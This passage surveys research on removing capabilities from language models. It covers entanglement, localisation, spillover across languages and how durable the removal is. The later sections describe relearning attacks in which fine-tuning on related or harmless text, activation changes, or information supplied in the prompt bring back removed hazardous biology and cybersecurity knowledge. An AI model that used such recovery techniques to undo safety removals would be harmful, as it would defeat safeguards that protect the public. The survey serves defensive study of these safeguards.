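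To check that it had worked, they averaged the last-layer activations for each of 1,024 passages from each group of subjects. Three statistical measures of the distance between the groups showed the same pattern. Biology moved away from the general text as the share of SGTM rose, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. It moved about two-thirds as far from the adjacent subjects. The adjacent subjects also moved away from the general text, but only a quarter to a third as far as biology did.

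They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to each model, without giving the methods any information about its training:

- **WGA** (weighted gradient ascent) raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, and lowers the loss on the retain set.
- **WDR** (weight divergence regularisation) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as it can from their original values.

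The researchers tried four to six settings of each method, with five runs per setting, and compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the most entangled model with the least entangled ones.

| Method | Extra damage to general text in the most entangled model | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
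| WDR | about 1.3 times as much, within the margin of error | same order, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. On both general text and adjacent subjects, the three models with the most SGTM formed one group and the other three formed another. None of the methods trained on adjacent text, so the benefit to medicine and chemistry came from the model's structure, not from retain data about those subjects.

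RMU did very little damage, about a hundredth as much as WDR on general text, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model with 20 per cent SGTM was also out of order, doing as well as the least entangled group. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on adjacent subjects may have been too small to detect. WDR may depend less on entanglement because its objective never refers to biology, though they don't test this.

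All six models trained on the same articles, and each method had the same forget and retain sets, which rules out the explanations that complicated earlier results. But the design can't change entanglement alone, as the researchers acknowledge. SGTM also changes where the biology is stored, so some of the benefit might come from storing it in one place. It probably changes how well the model learns biology too, since Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model was far behind on biology even before ablation. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses against its own starting point, but a 0.4 rise in loss may not represent the same amount of lost biology knowledge in every model. They also used only one model at each level of SGTM.

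Biology was the subject removed in all six cases, which matters for the sceptical argument. Biology and medicine overlap equally in all six, if overlap means what the two subjects have in common. Yet removing biology did up to four times as much damage in some models as in others. At least part of the damage therefore depends on how a model happened to organise its knowledge, which a developer can influence. The experiment doesn't show how small the damage could be, and it didn't test whether a model could recover the lost biology by reasoning.

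### Facts planted in known weights

*Localisation*, which is distinct from entanglement, concerns where in the weights a piece of knowledge is stored. If a method could find exactly those weights, it might remove the knowledge without affecting the rest. It is hard to check whether a method has found them in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which weights they are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, therefore built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored.

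They took 1,200 fictitious profiles from an existing collection, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the weights they allowed to store profile information. They then continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change every weight, while text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. When each group was assigned only 1 or 2 per cent, the models didn't memorise enough to be useful. The goal was to remove the information about three groups and keep the information about the other three.

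The researchers scored each method by how well its changes to individual weights identified the ones that held the target facts. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from that set ranks above one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and one that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5.

They tested AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose where to edit, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that can change any weight. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which uses the simple GradDiff method to change only the weights that hold the target facts. The table gives results for email addresses in the larger model. All but the last two columns are percentages.

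| Method | Target answers: tokens still correct | Retained answers: tokens still correct | Retained answers: probability | Change in MMLU, points | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

The existing methods did no better than chance, or barely better, at changing the right weights, even though Boglioni and colleagues scored each method's changes in whichever way suited it best. OracleGrad's high precision is expected because it was given the right weights, but it was also the only method that did well in every column. The model edited with MemFlex still produced the retained addresses, but with hardly any confidence. SimNPO preserved the addresses but lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 29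 points, compared with less than 3 points in the smaller model.

The researchers then tried to recover the removed details. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions and answers about other fictitious people, then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 target profiles. They counted a profile as leaked if any response contained the right detail. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the target set, SimNPO leaked some of it, and OracleGrad leaked the least. This supports the idea that changing the right weights erases knowledge, while changing other weights may only hide it.

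The exceptions make that conclusion less certain. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad on phone and licence numbers, although its precision was close to chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, but leaks were generally much rarer in that model, possibly because the attack was too weak for it. SimNPO and OracleGrad tended to leak the same profiles, so some facts may be hard to remove regardless of which part of the model a method targets.

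*LACUNA* also provides little evidence about close neighbours. The researchers stored the target and retained facts in separate weights, which is the condition the sceptic doubts. Some methods also removed the target poorly when the target and retained questions asked for the same kind of detail, such as two people's email addresses. AlphaEdit couldn't separate questions in the same format because their activations overlapped too much. The researchers therefore always paired different kinds of detail in the final tests, such as one person's email address with another's licence number.

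### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is stored

Other experiments had suggested that the location of the weights being changed hardly matters. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. It first compared three methods of locating the weights to change with picking weights at random. Random choice gave a better balance of forgetting and retention on both measures.

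This might only mean that the three search methods were bad. So they trained a model on the retained authors, froze it, and taught it the other authors by changing only a random tenth of the vectors that its MLPs write. They then tried to remove those authors by changing either the same tenth or a different tenth. If location matters, changing the same tenth should work better.

Using the right weights rather than the wrong ones made no detectable difference with any of four unlearning methods on either model. With NPO on the Llama model, for example, the score for balancing forgetting and retention was 0.619 with the right weights and 0.625 with the wrong ones, where higher is better. The researchers also trained the MLPs directly to reproduce the outputs they had before learning the target authors. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. Lee and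 colleagues conclude that there may be no single set of weights that a method has to change.

The two experiments make different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict *LACUNA*. Lee and colleagues ran the same method on the right and the wrong weights, whereas Boglioni and colleagues ran GradDiff on the right weights and different methods elsewhere. OracleGrad could also change only about 15 per cent of the eligible weights, which might protect general ability whichever weights they were. Without a run of GradDiff on an equally large random set, OracleGrad's better results can't be attributed to location alone. However, Lee and colleagues did not test whether removed facts came back, which is where location might matter most.

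Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They wanted models to name the wrong sport for certain athletes. Causal tracing, a common technique, finds the parts of a model that most affect its answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that these parts mainly turn knowledge into an answer, and that editing them leaves the knowledge in place. They looked instead for the earlier MLP layers that add the athlete's sport to the model's representation of the name.

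Both kinds of edit changed about the same number of weights, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers then retrained the edited models on half of the true facts. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the other half when causal tracing had been used to choose the weights to edit, but only about 20 per cent when the edit was to the earlier layers. The edit to the earlier layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. Editing random sets of MLP weights worked less well than editing the earlier layers, so the benefit didn't come just from editing MLPs.

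The gain for neighbours was smaller. In a separate test with facts of many kinds, the other edits changed somewhat more of the similar facts that should have stayed the same. The choice of layers made little difference when the target was every athlete in one sport, which is closer to removing a subject than to removing a list of facts. Guo and colleagues also identified the right layers by hand, using earlier findings on how models recall facts.

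Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. In the weights of two open models, they found vectors that each encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but directly ablating them removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract from the model.

These experiments give better evidence that the location of an edit affects how long a removal lasts than that it protects related capabilities. They also tested location at different scales. Lee and colleagues chose weights at random, so the right tenth and a wrong tenth of the same layers may do much the same job. Guo and colleagues compared layers that do different jobs. Knowing what a part of the model does may be more useful than knowing only that it changed when the model learned something.

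### How the training text was written

Entanglement also depends on the text a model learns from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same facts in different forms and then tried to remove some of them. One of their two collections has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people, and the other is based on the fictional authors in TOFU.

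In one version, each fact had its own short text. In another, a paragraph wove several facts together, such as that Richard Perry was born in Maryland in 1956, works as an airline pilot and has four children. In a third, a paragraph stated the same facts in separate sentences. The researchers then removed a few facts from each paragraph and tried to keep the others.

They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors, which first trains a copy of the model too hard on the target facts and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

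new weights = original weights − α × (overtrained weights − original weights)

A larger α removes more. Each method was tested at different removal strengths and scored on how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survived as the target disappeared. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate.

When each text contained one fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. With woven paragraphs, they fell to about 0.5 in all but one of the main comparisons, so the methods could hardly remove one fact without losing the others. It was easier to remove all the facts in a paragraph together, or to remove a single fact when the paragraph gave each fact its own sentence.

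Target facts were also harder to remove if the model had been trained on three different wordings of them, and retained facts with three wordings survived better. But removal worked better overall when every fact had three wordings. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads the model to store facts in a more orderly way.

Like the results from the six Wikipedia models, this is evidence that the subject doesn't set a fixed limit. A person's birthplace and occupation have no logical connection, but it was still hard to remove one and keep the other if the models had learned both from the same sentence. The facts were the same in each version, so the difficulty came from how the text was written.

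All of these models learned the facts in fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open whether the same holds for knowledge from a model's original training. If it does, ordinary scientific writing is a hard case, because a paper on a virus may describe its medical importance and its hazardous properties in one sentence. Only a developer who already knew what might need to be removed could rewrite such text before training, and that developer could also filter it out. Wu and colleagues answer that many removal requests arrive only after a model is in use, and that people differ in what they want removed.

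## Whether closer languages suffer more

If overlap makes skills hard to separate, removing a language should do the most damage to the languages closest to it. Languages suit this test because linguists can measure the distance between them without looking inside a model. The URIEL database, for example, compares languages by grammatical features such as word order. On its scale of syntactic distance, where 0 means no difference, Japanese is 0.40 from Korean and 0.87 from Arabic.

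Most of the recent studies that compare many languages remove a fact in one language, such as which prize an author won, and check whether the model can still state it in another. They provide only indirect evidence about removing a whole language, so that the model can no longer handle German on any subject but keeps its French. Damage to French is a failure when the goal is to remove German, whereas researchers who remove a fact in German usually want the model to lose it in French too.

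### Removing a fact in one language

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into ten languages. They trained Aya-Expanse, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model, on all ten versions, then used one language at a time to make it forget two of the 200 authors. When they applied the unlearning method GradDiff in English, the probability of the correct answers in English fell to almost zero. In French it fell to 25 per cent of its earlier value, in Korean to 32 per cent, in Russian to 50 per cent and in Hindi only to 88 per cent.

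Syntactic distance predicted the spread better than the other two kinds of linguistic distance they tried, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the unlearning method. Squaring these correlations shows that it accounts for only 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. The reported p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match a calculation that treats all 90 ordered pairs of languages as independent, although each language appears in 18 of them.

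Closer languages don't always suffer more. Korean is further from English than Russian is, but the model forgot more in Korean. Russian and Hebrew are the second-closest pair of the ten, yet unlearning in either left more than 60 per cent of the probability in the other. Distance also can't explain why the effect depends on which language is unlearned, because the distance between two languages is the same both ways. With a variant of GradDiff that also penalises changes to the model's other predictions, unlearning in English left 38 per cent of the probability in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 20 per cent in English.

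Facts about the other 198 authors are a better measure of collateral damage. On these facts, GradDiff did the most damage across languages between Japanese and Korean, which are also the closest pair in syntax. Unlearning in Japanese lowered the probability of the answers in Korean by 16 per cent, and unlearning in Korean lowered it in Japanese by 15 per cent. No other pair of different languages lost more than 13 per cent. The pattern was less clear on ordinary web text, where unlearning in Korean did the most harm to Japanese, but unlearning in either English or French did the most harm to Indonesian.

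Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) chose five languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* to separate the effects of language family and script. English and German share both family and alphabet. Turkish shares only the alphabet with English, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts about fictional authors in one language, then trained it in one language to say it didn't know the answers about 1 per cent of those authors. The table shows the change in its score on that 1 per cent, in points out of 100, when the questions were in the language in which it had learned the facts.

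| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

In the first two rows, the losses roughly follow how closely the languages are related. German lost 41 points when the unlearning was in English and 3 when it was in Chinese. But Turkish lost more than German when the unlearning was in English, although Turkish and English are unrelated. Xiang and colleagues suggest that smaller multilingual models work in a shared space of meanings anchored in whichever language dominated their training, so unlearning in that language affects other languages more. They also compare languages in which the model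 had not learned the facts, but those scores started between 4 and 16 points and had little room to fall.

Script can matter even when the language stays the same. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in the usual Hindi script. The grammar and vocabulary were identical, so linguistic distance can't explain the difference.

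In a much wider test, Skow and colleagues taught facts to three small models in one language at a time and checked 174 combinations of language and script. Languages that gained the most when the model learned the facts also tended to lose the most when it unlearned them. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain and the loss both include the score after learning. They had more practical success choosing three languages for unlearning by how similarly the model represented the same sentences across languages. This left 8 to 27 per cent less of the knowledge in the other languages than an average choice of three did.

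### Spanish, Italian and a shared core

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, included a fairly close pair of languages, Spanish and Italian. Most of the methods they tried failed to remove facts across languages. The exception was UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the weights that a set of facts uses and projects them out. The table gives UNLEARN's forget quality, a p-value from a statistical test on the model's answers. Values above 0.1 count as success. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

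| Unlearned in | Tested in | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Italian | 0.193 | 0.039 | 0.178 |
| English | Italian | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.183 |
| English | Spanish | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| English | Hindi | 0.040 | – | 0.040 |
| English | Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | – | 0.149 |

Forgetting spread to Italian worse from Spanish than from English in all three models, and it failed to spread from Spanish in Mixtral. We would expect the opposite if closeness governed the spread. The small differences mean little because a p-value doesn't measure how much a model forgot, but the table shows no sign of a special link between the two Romance languages. Writing Hindi in Latin letters made more difference.

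Lizzo and Heck then split the directions that UNLEARN found into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each one. When they removed the shared part, the model forgot the facts in every language and kept most of its general ability. When they removed one language's remainder, the model forgot the facts mainly in that language, and its general ability in that language fell modestly. Its recall of the facts and its general ability in the other languages were almost unchanged.

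The layer that a developer edits also affects which languages suffer. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, used RMU to remove high-school chemistry from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model while keeping history and law. They trained on English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested on those and four other languages. Editing layer 2 of 32 cut chemistry accuracy to 2 per cent or less in all seven languages, but accuracy on history and law fell from 62 per cent to zero in Italian, from 58 to 1 in German and from 63 to 10 in French. Editing layer 30 avoided this damage but removed almost none of the chemistry. Layers 9 and 16 worked best. The edit at layer 16 removed the chemistry and left accuracy on history and law at 59 per cent in Italian.

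The layer-2 result is useful for judging closeness because the retain set contained Spanish and Portuguese. Those two languages kept more than 60 per cent of their original scores, but Italian, which resembles them, did no better than German. The damage also depends on the method, since an equally early edit with SimNPO lowered the average history and law score only from 59 to 55 per cent. The absolute scores need some caution too. Before the researchers fine-tuned the model on the material, it scored 12 per cent or less on each of these tests, which is well below chance, so some of the zeros may reflect answers in the wrong form.

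### From facts to a whole language

These studies suggest that a model keeps much of a fact's meaning in a form that many languages share, mostly in its middle layers, and does more language-specific work in its early and late layers. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning a fact mainly changed the late layers, where the model turns meaning into the words of a particular language. A developer who wants to remove German might therefore be able to disrupt how the model reads and writes German and leave the shared meanings for French. If this is right, German's relatives would suffer only as far as the model uses the same components to read and write them.

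Experiments on facts are weak evidence about what happens when a language is removed. Spread between languages in these experiments shows that the languages share content, which someone removing a language wants to keep. Two languages could share every fact about an author even if they had no grammar in common. The facts also came from fine-tuning, while a model learns its languages throughout its original training and uses them for every word.

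Names are another problem, because a translated question about an author usually contains the same name, and often the same answer, as the original. Languages with the same alphabet therefore share pieces of text even when their grammars differ, so forgetting could spread from English to Turkish without any shared linguistic skill. This would also help explain why changing the script of Hindi had such a large effect.

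### Switching off a language

A few studies have disabled a language directly, and most report that the damage is largely limited to that language. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) switched off the neurons most active on one language, which made the model much worse at predicting that language but hardly affected the others. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern after ablating two features for each language. These methods select parts of the model that respond mainly to one language, so they leave much of what languages share untouched. That protects related languages but may leave a good deal of the target language intact.

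Even so, *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) found that switching off the neurons for Chinese harmed performance in Japanese, and vice versa. About a quarter of the neurons selected for the two languages were the same. Chinese and Japanese belong to different families but share many written characters, so the damage seems to reflect script more than language family.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove reading comprehension in one of seven languages at a time from Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Their first method shifts the activity of individual neurons away from values typical of the target language. It worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a large drop in at least one other language. English and German are the closest relatives among the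 seven, yet removing English did little harm to German. The large drop after removing Vietnamese occurred even though it is unrelated to the other six. Their second method was more selective, but it leaves the skill in the model because it only detects the target language and returns an error message.

The earlier removals of German and Spanish also leave open whether closer languages suffer more. The single-number German edit harmed Italian but not two other Romance languages, and the model that lost Spanish had never learned a closely related language.

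With programming languages, the effect of removing one language on another varies between models. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that ablating the neurons specific to C++ cut performance in Java, which has a similar syntax, by 35.8 per cent in a Llama model and 23.6 per cent in a larger Qwen model. Ablating the Python neurons cut JavaScript performance by 77.6 per cent in the Llama model but had a negligible effect in the Qwen model. In the Llama model, ablating the JavaScript neurons improved Python performance. The distance between Python and JavaScript is the same throughout, so the difference must come from how each model organised the two languages or from how well the method identified their neurons.

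### No test on a sister pair

There appears to be no published experiment that removes one of two sister languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, and measures the effect on the other. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu trained on both Spanish and Portuguese, but to remove chemistry, not a language. Skow and colleagues taught one model facts in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, and another model facts in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian, but they also targeted the facts for removal.

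The nearest evidence measures how much languages' neurons overlap, not what happens when one language is removed. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found strong overlap between the neurons selected for Indonesian and Malay, whose speakers can largely understand one another. Italian, French and Portuguese also shared some neurons. Ablating shared neurons would presumably harm both languages, but a developer removing Indonesian could ablate only the neurons it doesn't share with Malay. Nobody has reported how much Indonesian a model would lose that way, or how much Malay it would keep.

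## Whether the removed skill is erased or only hidden

Removing a skill does little to prevent misuse if a short round of fine-tuning brings it back, even if the removal spared every neighbouring skill. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights aren't released. The skill can also return by accident when someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

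If the removed skill returns quickly in a recovery test, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. A slow return is harder to interpret, because a model can also learn a subject it never knew.

### Uncovering old knowledge or learning it afresh

If researchers retrain a model on the same facts they test, a good score doesn't show that those facts were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by splitting the removed facts into two groups that gave no clues about each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Any large improvement on the second group had to come from information still in the weights.

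Their definition of erasure is strict. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method, then *U* has erased the answer only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from chance variation.

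Deeb and Roger applied GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They summarised the results as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25 per cent accuracy on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would still mean that about four fifths of its accuracy above chance had returned.

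For invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. Recovery tests on facts learned in fine-tuning, including TOFU's invented authors, may therefore make a removal look more durable than it would be for virology or German.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the retraining text doesn't have to contain the missing answers. They made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it produced her name again. On hazardous biology, fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text restored most of the quality of the model's answers. A language model graded these answers at 5.9 before unlearning, between 1 and 1.7 after it, and between 5.1 and 5.2 after retraining. Such text could easily come from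 neighbouring subjects, so someone fine-tuning the model to be a better biology tutor could unintentionally bring back what the developer had removed.

Deeb and Roger's test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as coding, because practice on one part of a skill also teaches the rest. For a skill or a whole subject, researchers usually measure how much retraining the model needs to regain it, but Deeb and Roger point out that this measure is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model trained without the target can serve as the baseline because it has no hidden knowledge to recover and must learn the subject from scratch. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) and the tests of SGTM and GRAM all use this baseline.

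### How long a model takes to relearn biology

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on a mix of biology and other articles until each model predicted biology text as well as one trained on all the data.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. To recover, the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount of biology text, and the RMU model needed about a tenth. The SGTM model recovered no faster than the filtered models, which had never trained on the articles labelled as biology. This is good evidence that the SGTM model's general weights held little hidden biology.

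The RMU result shows only that one unlearning method, applied to one small model, left most of the biology knowledge easy to recover. The figures are all multiples of 25 steps, which suggests that the researchers checked progress at that interval. If so, 325 and 350 steps could be only one check apart.

SGTM could have an unfair advantage here because it left the model slightly worse at general text than filtering did, and a weaker model may relearn anything more slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on unfinished versions of the two filtered models, taken from late in training, when they were about as good at general text as the finished SGTM model.

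The SGTM model now recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, then followed the same path as the other model's. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM hid some of the biology only superficially but removed much of it deeply. General weakness may therefore explain SGTM's small lead over the weak filter. It is unlikely to explain the sevenfold gap between SGTM and RMU, because the weakly filtered model started with better general knowledge than SGTM and still took 325 steps to recover.

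### What half a million tokens bring back

Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of retraining text and measured how much of the removed subject each model recovered. In the tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, they retrained each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject and kept its best result. With 800-million-parameter models, GRAM and the LoRA method resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while retraining restored most of what MaxEnt had removed.

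Exact figures are available for the children's stories, where the retraining sample was even smaller. The table shows the compute ratio on the removed topics. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as the model trained on everything.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRAs on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |
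| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models were never trained on the removed topics, so their rise of 0.09 must be new learning. GRAM rose by the same amount, so the test showed no sign of hidden knowledge in its core. MaxEnt rose by 0.14 and ended almost level with the model trained on everything. DEMix barely recovered, but it was bad at every kind of story, so this is weak evidence that the skill was erased.

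The LoRA method's good result is no surprise, since removing the LoRA restores the filtered model.

Retraining appeared to bring back less of the removed subjects as model size increased. In the smallest models, with 50 million parameters, it brought back a good deal, even after filtering. In larger models, results after retraining moved steadily closer to those before it. GRAM and the LoRA method gave results similar to filtering at every size.

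Much of this trend probably comes from the design of the test, as Roland and colleagues partly acknowledge. They gave larger models more training text but kept the retraining sample the same size. That sample, half a million tokens, equals about a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2 per cent of that in the 5-billion-parameter model's. A fairer test of scale would increase the sample along with the training data. The researchers say that their retraining budget represents an adversary with limited resources, and that with much more text or computing power even a filtered model would partly recover the skill.

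### 300 million tokens, and text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues used far more fine-tuning, training their 6.9-billion-parameter models for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on text related to the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models protected by Circuit Breakers, with or without added adversarial training. They reported that filtering outperformed existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

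They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change, but the protection Circuit Breakers provided quickly wore off. This matters for developers who expect customers to adapt a model for harmless purposes.

The filtered models resisted recovery of the removed skill less well in one test that altered their internal activations instead of their weights. This raised their scores when the questions included answer options, but not when the options were left out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, these tricks may also explain some of the apparent recovery in other multiple-choice tests.

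Filtering does not protect against misuse when the prompt supplies the information, as in the questions about scientific abstracts. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore regain some of the missing knowledge without any change to its weights. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

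O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount in absolute terms. Somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle may be getting good data, since creating the WMDP questions and texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. They leave open how much data an attacker would need and how good it would have to be.

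### Facts that stayed lost after retraining

Among methods that change a finished model, Sondej and Yang make the strongest claim of durable removal. They tested their method, CIR, as Deeb and Roger proposed, by retraining the model on some of the facts and measuring its accuracy on others. The drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with Circuit Breakers, the best competing method, on the biology questions, and 30 times as large on the cybersecurity questions.

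These ratios are so large mainly because Circuit Breakers, the competing method, barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so an 80-fold advantage means Circuit Breakers reduced it by at most 1.25 points. A tiny change in that figure would greatly change the ratio. The test was also small, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions in the final comparison and only about a fifth of each set left for measuring recovery.

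Sondej and Yang also say that CIR did 30 times less damage to general performance than the other methods. This figure only reflects the damage limits they set, 0.1 per cent for CIR and 3 per cent for the others, so the methods were not compared at the same level of damage.

Absolute accuracy is easier to interpret. A version of CIR that used no retain data still scored 51 per cent on biology and 41 per cent on cybersecurity after retraining, well above chance. The full version kept accuracy lower. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guessing the longest option. On the cybersecurity questions where retraining raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent on the rest.

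CIR's results are still notable, because Deeb and Roger found that most of the knowledge came back under a similar test. But no one appears to have compared CIR with a model that never learned the facts, so it's hard to say how close it comes to filtering.

### Why these results don't form a ranking

The approaches can't be ranked by the number of tokens they withstood, because the figures of 300 million for *Deep Ignorance*, 92 million for SGTM and half a million for GRAM measure different things.

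| Test | Model size (parameters) | What the researchers fixed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Full recovery of biology | Retraining needed |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Compute ratio |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to about 300 million tokens | Accuracy on WMDP |
| Sondej and Yang | 8 billion | Retraining on separate facts | Accuracy on the other facts |

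Shilov and colleagues continued training until SGTM's protection was gone and the model's knowledge of biology had fully returned, which took 92 million tokens. Roland and colleagues' figure of half a million tokens marks only where they stopped supplying new text. It also counts distinct text, which the models could read many times, whereas the 92 million counts every biology token the model processed.

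The targets differ too. A model can get better at predicting Wikipedia's biology articles by learning common terms and the usual way of describing a species, but it can answer a WMDP question correctly only if it has a particular fact or guesses right. The first three tests also count new learning as recovery, while Sondej and Yang tried to exclude it from theirs.

The tests also lack a common baseline. SGTM beat RMU, GRAM beat MaxEnt, and CIR and *Deep Ignorance* beat Circuit Breakers. The success of an unlearning method depends heavily on its settings, so SGTM's sevenfold advantage over one version of RMU can't be used to predict how it would compare with CIR.

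A method can also appear durable because it has ruined the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained eleven unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The RMU version, whose general behaviour was largely intact, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP questions. The versions whose general behaviour had changed most regained little, because they had already collapsed.

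Researchers can make fairer comparisons within a single experiment. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves a model at many points during unlearning and compares methods at points where they have removed about the same amount, with the same limit on general damage to the model. Nobody has published such a comparison of SGTM, GRAM, filtering and CIR. It would be expensive because all but CIR require training a model from scratch.

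### Whether sparing neighbours makes recovery easier

Precise removal may well be less durable than broad removal. A model that keeps all the neighbouring subjects could relearn the removed one faster, just as a student who knows biology learns virology faster than one who doesn't.

Shilov and colleagues' strict filter did far more damage to the adjacent subjects than their weak one, but it delayed the return of biology only from 325 to 350 retraining steps. This rough comparison suggests that losing most of the neighbouring knowledge added very little protection, at least in small models retrained on plenty of biology. Someone retraining a model on much less text might benefit more from what it already knows.

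In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine and kept biology by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. At the same loss on medical text, this harmed biology less than document filtering did. They report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, so filtering can preserve a closely related capability and still make the removed one hard to recover. But this comparison doesn't show whether keeping biology made medicine easier to relearn.

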